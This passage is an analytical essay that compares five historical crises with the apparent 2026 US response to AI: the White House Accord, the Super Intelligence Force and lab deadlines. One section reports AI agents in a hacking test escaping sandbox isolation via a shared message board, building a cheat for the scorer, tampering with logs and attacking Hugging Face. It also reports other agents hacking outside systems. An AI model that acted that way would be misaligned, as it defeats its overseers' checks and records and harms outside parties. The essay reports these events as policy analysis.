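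Green and Armstrong also retell a story from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman about a team designing a school course. Its members expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. Kahneman asked an experienced course designer on the team to recall similar projects. The designer said that about 40 per cent of such teams had given up and that none of the others had finished in under seven years. The course took eight years. Because the designer recalled many cases instead of one, his analogies gave him a base rate.

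Later tests had mixed results. In 2015 the forecasting researcher Konstantinos Nikolopoulos and colleagues found that structured analogies improved on unaided judgement by about 8 per cent and group discussion by about 54 per cent. The group discussion result conflicts with the earlier finding on collaboration. In geopolitical forecasting tournaments, the best forecasters refer to sets of comparable cases more often than others do when explaining their predictions.

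Role-play may predict better than both methods. In tests on conflicts like the eight above, forecasts from people who acted out the parties' roles were right 62 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for structured analogies. This gives some support to *AI 2027*, whose account of the White House relies more on wargames than on history.

### The atomic bomb with its differences listed

Suppose a forecaster takes up the workshop's question of whether a US government project will build the first AI that speeds up AI research tenfold. Someone who relies on the bomb alone will answer yes. The method of Neustadt and May would first produce a list like this:

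| Feature | The bomb in 1942 | AI in late 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign rival | Officials feared a German bomb | Officials fear China's progress | Likeness |
| Cost | Huge for its time | Huge | Likeness |
| War | The country was fighting a world war | Rivalry with China, but no war | Difference, though a cold war may be starting |
| Owners | No company made bombs | Several rich companies make AI | Difference |
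| Buyers | The government alone | Mostly businesses and the public | Difference |

The historical count gives numbers for some of these rows. The government controlled 7.7 innovations and did not control the other 19.8, so the starting odds of government control are 7.7 ÷ 19.8, or 0.39. Each feature multiplies those odds by the share of controlled innovations that had it, divided by the share of the other innovations that had it.

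- High cost: 39 per cent of the controlled innovations were expensive, compared with 25 per cent of the rest, a multiplier of 1.54.
- World war or cold war: 70 per cent compared with 51 per cent, a multiplier of 1.36.
- Peace: 30 per cent compared with 49 per cent, a multiplier of 0.62.

If the rivalry with China counts as a cold war, the odds are 0.39 × 1.54 × 1.36 = 0.82, which is a probability of 45 per cent. If it counts as peace, they are 0.39 × 1.54 × 0.62 = 0.37, or 27 per cent.

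The count omits powerful owners and private customers, so the forecaster has to judge how much they matter. Halving the odds once to account for both gives 29 per cent in a cold war and 16 per cent in peacetime. The cold-war figure is close to the workshop's average of 34 per cent. In a scenario with an alarm on 1 March 2028, a full-scale government programme by August 2029 would then become the less likely outcome. If the government did take the lead, the rows on owners and buyers suggest that it would coordinate existing labs before building its own.

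These figures are rough. The halving is a guess, and multiplying by both cost and war probably counts some evidence twice, because the government ran some of its most expensive projects in wartime. Rescoring the aeroplane and the genome would lower the multiplier for war to about 1. But because each assumption is stated, a reader who disagrees with one can change its number and see the effect.

A forecaster can use Alexander's question to decide what to watch for. If China blockaded Taiwan and the United States went to war, the peacetime multiplier would no longer apply. The owners would also find it harder to refuse the government, and a forecaster who dropped the halving for that reason would return to an estimate of 45 per cent.

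## What the precedents share, and how they compare with 2026

Forecasts improve when people compare several cases, so the table compares the five main precedents. Each response lag starts at the trigger that forecasters usually choose.

| | Atomic bomb | Space race | September 2001 | Financial crisis | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Einstein's letter, August 1939 | Sputnik, October 1957 | The attacks, 11 September 2001 | Lehman's bankruptcy, 15 September 2008 | First reports, 31 December 2019 |
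| First money | 6 months | 4 months | 7 days | 1 day | 66 days |
| First major law | 84 months | 10 months | 7 days | 18 days | 66 days |
| Full-scale action | 40 months (bomb plants) | 44 months (Moon programme) | 26 days (war in Afghanistan) | 28 days (bank shares) | 87 days (CARES Act) |
| Form of intervention | Contracts, government-owned plants | New agencies, grants, contracts | Military force, compulsory powers, new agencies | Loans, purchases of shares | Relief money, advance purchases |
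| Who did the work | Companies and universities, under the Army | NASA and its contractors | The armed forces, federal agencies, telephone companies | The Federal Reserve, the Treasury, large banks | States, hospitals, drug companies |
| What lasted | State control of nuclear material | NASA, DARPA | Homeland security department, federal airport screening | Dodd-Frank Act, control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | No new department |

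The response times are measured from different kinds of event, so the government may not have become as much faster since 1957 as it seems. Einstein's letter was a warning about a weapon that nobody had built. The attacks of 2001 and the collapse of Lehman were disasters, and officials had received warnings about both. The CIA gave a briefing about hijack training in December 1998, 33 months before the attacks, but the response began only after them. The 2008 response could be measured from the collapse of Bear Stearns in March, almost seven months before the rescue law. The National Security Council had also warned Eisenhower before Sputnik, in a May 1955 paper, that the first country to launch a satellite would gain considerable prestige.

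In every case, the US government was slow to act after the first serious warning. It moved within weeks only when people were already dying or markets were already falling.

### Old powers and ready drafts

The fastest steps mostly relied on powers that officials already had. A 1930s law allowed the Federal Reserve to lend to AIG overnight, and McElroy could create ARPA with a directive. New laws passed quickly when someone had already written most of the text, as with the PATRIOT Act, or when the text was very short, as with the 2001 authorization of force, whose central sentence has 60 words.

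These conditions help the government act quickly but do not guarantee that it will. In 2020 officials had a pandemic playbook and broad emergency powers, but they still lost most of February.

Private firms did much of the work in all five cases. DuPont ran a plutonium plant, NASA's contractors employed ten times as many people as NASA did, and JPMorgan absorbed Bear Stearns. The main exception is airport screening, which the government took over from private contractors after they failed at it.

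Permanent institutions came later than emergency action. NASA opened after 12 months, the law creating the Department of Homeland Security was enacted after 14, and the Dodd-Frank Act after 22. The Atomic Energy Act took seven years. None of the five cases therefore supports a scenario in which Congress creates a powerful AI agency within a few weeks of a shock, although a small research office like ARPA could appear within months.

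### Ownership and secrecy

The precedents differ most on ownership. The government owned the bomb plants and most of AIG, but took no stake in the aerospace companies of the 1960s or the vaccine makers of 2020. It did not take a healthy company from owners who wanted to keep it in any of the five cases. It built the bomb plants itself, and AIG and General Motors had run out of money. A forecaster who expects the government to seize a profitable lab has to cite the railways or the steel mills instead.

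The precedents also differ in how much the government kept secret. Congress financed the atomic bomb without knowing what it was, but debated Apollo's budget in public every year. In 2001 Congress passed the PATRIOT Act openly while the president secretly authorized surveillance without warrants. The Federal Reserve announced the AIG loan immediately but withheld the names of many other borrowers until December 2010, when the Dodd-Frank Act forced it to publish them.

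The kind of danger explains some of this. Officials hid methods that an enemy could copy or evade, and publicised programmes that needed voters' support or were meant to calm investors. AI gives them reasons to do both, because a government would want to hide how a model breaks into a bank but also reassure the bank's customers.

### Does government shrink again?

In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economist Robert Higgs argued that the US government grows during emergencies and shrinks afterwards, but not to its old size. He called this a ratchet. Emergencies leave behind legal precedents and a public used to a larger government, as well as larger budgets.

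The atomic bomb program fits this pattern well. The Atomic Energy Commission inherited about 44,000 workers when it took over the program in January 1947, roughly a third of the wartime peak but up from none before the war. The response to the 2001 attacks also fits. Congress authorized much of the secret surveillance by statute in 2008 and ended the bulk collection of domestic phone records in 2015, but the Department of Homeland Security and the federal airport screeners remain.

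Whether the space race produced a ratchet depends on the starting point. NASA's share of federal spending was about 1 per cent in 1961 and again in 1975, so the Moon programme produced no ratchet on this measure. If the comparison starts at Sputnik, the ratchet was large, because the agency that NASA replaced had received only about 0.1 per cent.

The two most recent crises fit Higgs less well. After 2008 the government sold most of its shares, and Congress took away the Federal Reserve's power to rescue a single firm. Federal spending rose from 21 per cent of GDP in 2019 to 31 per cent in 2020 because of COVID-19, and was still around 23 per cent in 2023, though rising interest costs and an ageing population explain part of the increase since 2019. But many states ended up with weaker emergency powers over public health than they had before the pandemic.

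So Higgs's claim holds better for agencies than for powers. A new agency has staff, a budget and supporters in Congress who will defend it. When an existing body stretches an old power, judges and legislators may cut that power back after the emergency. Five cases cannot prove this rule, but they suggest that an AI agency would probably last, while a president who used an old law to order labs to stop training might leave later presidents with less authority.

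Higgs also studied the depression of the 1890s, a crisis in which the government hardly grew. President Grover Cleveland and his allies resisted most demands for federal help because they thought such help was wrong. Higgs concluded that a crisis enlarges the government only when enough influential people believe the government should grow. That condition matters for 2026 because the administration came to office promising to remove rules on AI.

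### From the break-in to the December deadlines

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. The agents ran in separate sandboxes, closed environments that should have kept them apart. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to use a shared message board that OpenAI had not approved. Within four hours they had developed a universal cheat for the test. They then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept it, and tried to tamper with logs. In the process, hundreds of agents joined an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI dates the incident to 7–13 July.

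| Step | Date | Days after 7 July |
|---|---|---|
| Outside investigators publish their report | 26 August 2026 | 50 |
| Six companies sign the White House Accord | 29 September | 84 |
| Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force | 4 October | 89 |
| The Force adopts its charter | 15 October | 100 |
| Companies agree to dates for their promises | 3 December | 149 |
| Deadline for safety teams and outside auditors | 31 December | 177 |
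| Deadline for minimum internal standards | 31 January 2027 | 208 |

Anthropic also reported that its agents had hacked into other companies' systems. In September Amodei called for slower improvement of AI models, and several rivals supported him. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll from 17–20 September in which 73 per cent of respondents feared that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 per cent thought it would be good to slow AI development.

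On 29 September President Trump had lunch with technology executives and published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his preferred name for AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it. The one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Trump called it "morally binding", so a company can break it without legal penalty. The document mentions possible future laws or regulations only vaguely. Amodei told reporters it was "a start", while David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

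Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office (ABC News, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal*, 2026). Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff.

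The Force held its first official meeting on 15 October, which started a 120-day clock. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the Force asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology to assess three areas of risk: cybersecurity and infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the Force also told the labs to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

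The Accord set out four commitments but no dates. On 3 December the companies, with SpaceX now representing xAI, agreed to form internal safety teams, hire outside auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by the end of the year. They promised minimum standards for those controls by 31 January, and will "aim" to have independent board committees review compliance by the same day. The promises are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

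### What the break-in explains

Each event in this timeline, starting with the break-in, may have helped cause the next, but the evidence is better for some links than for others.

The later links are well documented. At the September meeting Trump said he was considering a board of ten people to oversee AI safety and would soon name an official to lead AI policy, and he announced the Force within the week. The December meeting was about carrying out the Accord, but the Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that officials and companies also discussed new discoveries about weaknesses in cryptography, which they said posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Nobody has shown that those discoveries made the deadlines earlier.

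The link between the break-in and the Accord is plausible but less certain. The companies promised to work to ensure that their tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", which describes what the agents had done in July. Basu calls the Accord Washington's response to a series of safety failures. But officials had other reasons to act. Congressional elections were due on 3 November, many communities were angry about new data centres, and Amodei's appeal had made the labs' own doubts front-page news. The White House has not said how much each of these influenced it.

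The break-in cannot explain why the government chose a voluntary agreement, because the government had chosen that approach months earlier. Google, Microsoft and xAI had already agreed to let the Commerce Department test early versions of their models, according to giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary review of frontier models. It also directed the Treasury and two security agencies to create a clearinghouse for software flaws in voluntary collaboration with industry, CGTN (2026) reports. In 2023, President Biden had also relied heavily on voluntary commitments, although he required some companies to share their test results.

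The administration has been open about this preference. On the day of the Accord, Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026) describes preventing excessive rules as part of the Force's job. The break-in therefore probably affected the Accord's timing and subject, but not its form. Similarly, the DeepSeek shock in 2025 strengthened a policy that the White House already favoured.

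The policy could still change. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) describes Trump's cabinet as "fiercely divided" over AI, and the Force has to reconcile the factions.

### Five timetables applied to 2026

If the break-in counts as the trigger, each precedent gives a different prediction for the day of the Accord and for the day the companies agreed to deadlines.

| Precedent | Day 84 (29 September 2026) | Day 149 (3 December 2026) |
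|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | A committee has held its first meeting | The committee has asked for materials but has no money |
| Space race | The president has a new science adviser | The Pentagon has a new research agency |
| September 2001 | War, a rescue for industry, wider surveillance, a new screening agency | No further large step |
| Financial crisis | A $700 billion rescue fund, public stakes in large banks | Loans to carmakers, but no lasting rules |
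| COVID-19 | A national emergency, with a huge relief law three days away | A crash programme for a remedy |
| What happened | A voluntary agreement | A task force and dated promises |

The atomic bomb precedent has the timetable closest to that of 2026. The uranium committee first met 80 days after the date on Einstein's letter, and Trump announced the Force 89 days after the break-in began. The timetables of the three most recent precedents are much less similar. In 2001 the government went to war, and in 2008 it spent hundreds of billions of dollars, within the time it took to obtain a one-page promise in 2026.

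A defender of those precedents could fairly object that the break-in was not a disaster, since nobody died and no market crashed. On this view, July 2026 is like a moment before the trigger, such as the embassy bombings of 1998, the rescue of Bear Stearns or the first weeks of January 2020. Officials did little to change the rules at home after any of those, so a forecaster should have expected the Accord.

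The objection is probably right, but it makes the precedents hard to test. If Washington had responded with sweeping laws, the same forecaster could have cited 11 September as the precedent for the break-in. To test the precedents fairly, a forecaster has to decide in advance which events count as triggers. A rule such as "at least a hundred deaths, or a fall of a fifth in share prices" would work, even if the exact numbers are arbitrary.

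None of the five precedents would have predicted Amodei's appeal in September. The airlines asked for money after the attacks of 2001, and the banks wanted loans in 2008. The biologists' proposal in 1974 to pause some of their own DNA experiments is a closer match. But the biologists did not have investors, while each AI lab in 2026 had a commercial reason to want its rivals to slow down too.

### The uranium committee, Eisenhower or neither

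Like the uranium committee of 1939, the Force began as a small group of officials who had to find out how serious a new technology was before anyone spent much money on it. The institutions also overlap, since the director of the National Bureau of Standards chaired the uranium committee, and the Commerce Department office that tests AI models is part of the bureau's modern successor.

The uranium committee of 1939 and the Force had different tasks, though. The committee had to find out whether a bomb was possible, and a handful of physicists needed its support to continue their work. In 2026 AI already works, the labs have plenty of money, and officials want to know whether anyone can control AI. The committee was a slow start to building the bomb, while the Force could be a slow start to regulation or lead to nothing.

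Trump's attitude is closer to Eisenhower's. Both presidents played down public alarm and trusted the country's existing approach. On the day of the Accord, Trump promised not to "stifle" the technology, and his task force sought advice from a council that traces back to the science committee Eisenhower brought into the White House after Sputnik. But Eisenhower had private reasons for his calm, because American spy planes had been photographing Soviet territory since 1956 and he knew more than his critics did. Trump's officials know less about the newest models than the companies do, yet they are trying to reassure the public about those companies. Eisenhower also signed two major laws within a year of Sputnik, partly because his opponents controlled Congress and held hearings.

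The Accord resembles neither. In it, the companies that caused the problem promise to supervise themselves, and no such promise was central to the government's response in any of the five cases. There was one shortly before the 2008 financial crisis. From 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervised the five largest American investment banks under a programme that they could join or leave at will. By late September 2008 Lehman was bankrupt, JPMorgan had taken over Bear Stearns, and the other three had sold themselves or become ordinary bank holding companies. The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, closed the programme and said the crisis had made it "abundantly clear that voluntary regulation does not work".

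The railway companies' voluntary board also failed in 1917, lasting about eight months before Wilson took over the railways. Two failures don't show that every voluntary scheme will fail, particularly since people tend to remember the ones that collapsed. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that self-regulation can work if the government and others are closely involved.

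The Accord takes its methods from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in July 2002, about eight months after the energy company Enron went bankrupt amid an accounting scandal. The Act's main tools are internal controls, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. It also made executives certify their accounts, threatened those who knowingly lied with up to 20 years in prison, and created a body to inspect the auditors. The Accord has no such penalties or inspectors. Accountants in 2002 also had decades of agreed rules about what a company's books should contain, while AI auditors have none. The labs will choose and pay their own auditors, much as banks before 2008 paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and those ratings were far too generous.

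The best analogy is therefore a mixture of precedents. The government's timetable so far looks like that of 1939, and the president's attitude looks like the president's in 1957. The government's main instrument looks like a voluntary version of the 2002 accounting reforms, a precedent that forecasters of AI policy rarely mention.

The secrecy is mixed as well. Trump published the Accord on social media, but the review process under the June order is confidential. On 9 September a coalition asked him to release it, in a letter published by the advocacy group ARI (2026). This combination of a public promise and a private arrangement with companies is closer to 2001 than to the complete secrecy of the bomb.

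The next few months will help show which of these comparisons fits best. If events followed the atomic bomb timetable, a small amount of new funding would arrive around 25 January 2027, while under the Sputnik timetable Congress would pass a major law by about 1 May. The Force's 120-day period ends on 12 February.

### What is new about AI

In all five cases the government had, or could quickly hire, people who understood the problem as well as the companies did. The physicists who designed the bomb came mostly from universities. NASA employed enough engineers to check its contractors' work. Bank examiners had a legal right to inspect the books in 2008, although they missed a great deal. Government scientists helped design Moderna's vaccine.

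Most of the leading experts on frontier AI work for the labs, which also have the computers and models needed for their research. The officials in charge of the Force are experts in intelligence, finance, competition law and personnel. They can recruit advisers, but the best-informed candidates often own shares in the companies under review. Banning these candidates would remove the conflict of interest but also exclude much of the available expertise.

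The technology also changes while the government is responding to it. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months gives a rough measure:

growth during the response = 2^(months of lag ÷ 3.6)

The Force's deadline comes 7.2 months after the break-in, so models would by then handle tasks four times as long as in July. A law that took 14 months, like the one creating the homeland security department, would arrive after a sixteenfold increase, and one that took 22 months, like the Dodd-Frank Act, after about a seventyfold increase. These figures assume that the trend continues, and longer tasks do not translate directly into more danger. Even so, a rule about what the agents did in July could be out of date before anyone enforces it.

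The virus also changed during the pandemic, and new variants weakened vaccines' protection against infection, but a vaccine designed in January 2020 still prevented many deaths two years later. By contrast, a security measure that contains an AI model in July may fail completely against the successor that the same company will deliberately release.

Officials also depend on the labs to tell them what has happened. Anyone with a suitable radio could hear Sputnik, and stock exchanges in 2008 and hospitals in 2020 reported their own figures, but the evidence of the agents' behaviour in July was mainly on OpenAI's computers. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe how two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. OpenAI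 could redact their report, but they say the company removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they disclose.

Even that short visit changed the account of the break-in. OpenAI had first reported that the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal the test's solutions, according to The Decoder. The investigators concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be looking for how the test was scored. A rule that only required the answers to be hidden would not stop agents looking for the scoring system.

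Basu notes that the *New York Times* reported on the day of the Accord that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the hacking. Before most of the earlier crises, officials had their own sources, even if they used them badly. CIA analysts, for example, warned about al-Qaeda. But warnings inside an AI lab reach the government only if the company passes them on or an employee leaks them.

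METR had already documented dozens of other such incidents across all the major AI companies. It wants companies to log these incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the companies' own investigations. After an airliner crashes, federal investigators can demand the flight recorders and maintenance records without the airline's consent, but the Accord gives nobody that power over a lab.
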